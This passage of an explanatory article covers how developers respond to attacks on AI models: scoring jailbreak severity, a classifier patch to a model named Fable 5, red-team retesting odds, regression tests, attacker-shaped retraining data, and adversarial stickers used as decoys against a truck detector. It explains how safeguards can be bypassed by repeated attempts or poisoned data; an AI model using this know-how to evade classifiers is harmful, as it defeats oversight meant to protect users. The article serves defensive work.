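The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December. The Forum's factors are very similar to those in a draft Anthropic published in July, which gives more detail on scoring. Anthropic's draft has five levels, from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. It would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

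These ratings can help a developer decide whether to withdraw a model, restrict it or just schedule a patch. They are less useful for predicting whether the patch will stop later attacks, because a narrow jailbreak with a low rating may still have many variants. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the rating if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Assessors may never lower the rating below the calculated level.

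### Patching, and attacking again

Anthropic patched Fable 5 by training a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and that anything that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

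The 99 per cent figure applies to the "same attack, new input" level. Even there, if a technique succeeded 1 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Developers therefore need to watch for users who trigger the classifier repeatedly.

The next step is to rerun the attack methods on the patched model. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the patch. Anthropic reports that they found both versions "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no success rate for attacks developed against the new classifier. The company also invited outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks, so the search continues after release.

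If an attack method succeeded 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent attempts by a red team would all fail only about 5 per cent of the time. So 300 failures are fairly good evidence that the method now succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, but they are no evidence about methods the team did not try.

The developer should also run regression tests, which check whether the patch has broken anything that used to work. The truck detector's tests would include ordinary images, scenes where operators had learned to rely on the detector, and every attack that earlier patches stopped. If the tests left out the old attacks, the developer could miss a failure like the one in the image classifier, which lost its protection against warping two patches later.

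Another risk comes from the training data for the patch, which the attacker helped create. The National Academies warn that an adversary may use such data to push a retrained model in a direction that benefits the adversary. In every recovered photograph, the sticker is on a truck. A detector retrained on these photographs might learn that the sticker means "truck", and the attacker could then put stickers on empty sheds to create decoys. To prevent this, the developer can add pictures of the sticker on other objects to the training set and hold some out for the regression tests.

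### Briefing operators and restoring use

Training people takes longer than deploying a patch, so for some weeks operators may be using the patched model with habits they learned on the old one. If the patch made the detector worse in snow, somebody has to tell them before the next snowy flight. A short temporary rule, such as "have a person check every snow scene", can serve until proper training is ready.

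Operators also need practice in overruling the model. According to Defense One, Chinese military writers recommend adding deception to simulations and war games, so that instructors can see when officers override a wrong algorithm and ask them why. The article urges American forces to include real and fake targets in every major exercise. To train operators of a patched detector, instructors could include scenes with newly computed stickers. This would also show whether operators act on the patch notice.

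The developer can then restore the model in stages. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and reopened Fable 5 to the public five days later. The truck detector's operators could first run the patched version while people keep checking the same scenes. If the spot checks go well, the operators could start relying on the detector's "no truck" results for low-risk decisions, and only later for routing convoys.

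Temporary approvals make this easier. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes US rules from September 2026 for counter-drone equipment. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not concern AI models as such, but a similar rule for them would need to specify whether a patch counts as a material change. New weights probably should count, since even a small update can introduce errors that the old model didn't make.

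### When a quick patch is enough

These procedures take time and money, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that most attacks designed to hide objects are impractical outside the laboratory. If they are right, an organisation could spend a great deal on reviews and red teams to prevent something that hardly ever happens, while a useful model goes unused. The memo on counter-drone equipment similarly tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The withdrawal of Fable 5 did this kind of harm, because people who defend computer systems lost access to it along with everyone else.

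But Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left decoys for later work. They also expect the risk to change as attacks improve, so they recommend precautions despite their conclusion. Random spot checks are a sensible first step because they take fairly few resources and help show whether the more demanding measures are necessary.

A quick patch is enough when the next failure would do little harm. A hobbyist whose Go program loses to a known trick can add a rule and keep using it. A quick patch is also enough for a jailbreak that gives people only what they could already find with a search engine, or a decoy that an analyst recognises after a few wasted minutes.

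Patching may also be enough when new attacks are slow to make and easy to see. If an opponent needs 30 days to repaint a pattern the size of a football field, and the defenders need three days to notice it and one to patch the detector, the exposure formula gives about 12 per cent. Operators could accept that for routine surveillance, but not when watching for a convoy that passes only once.
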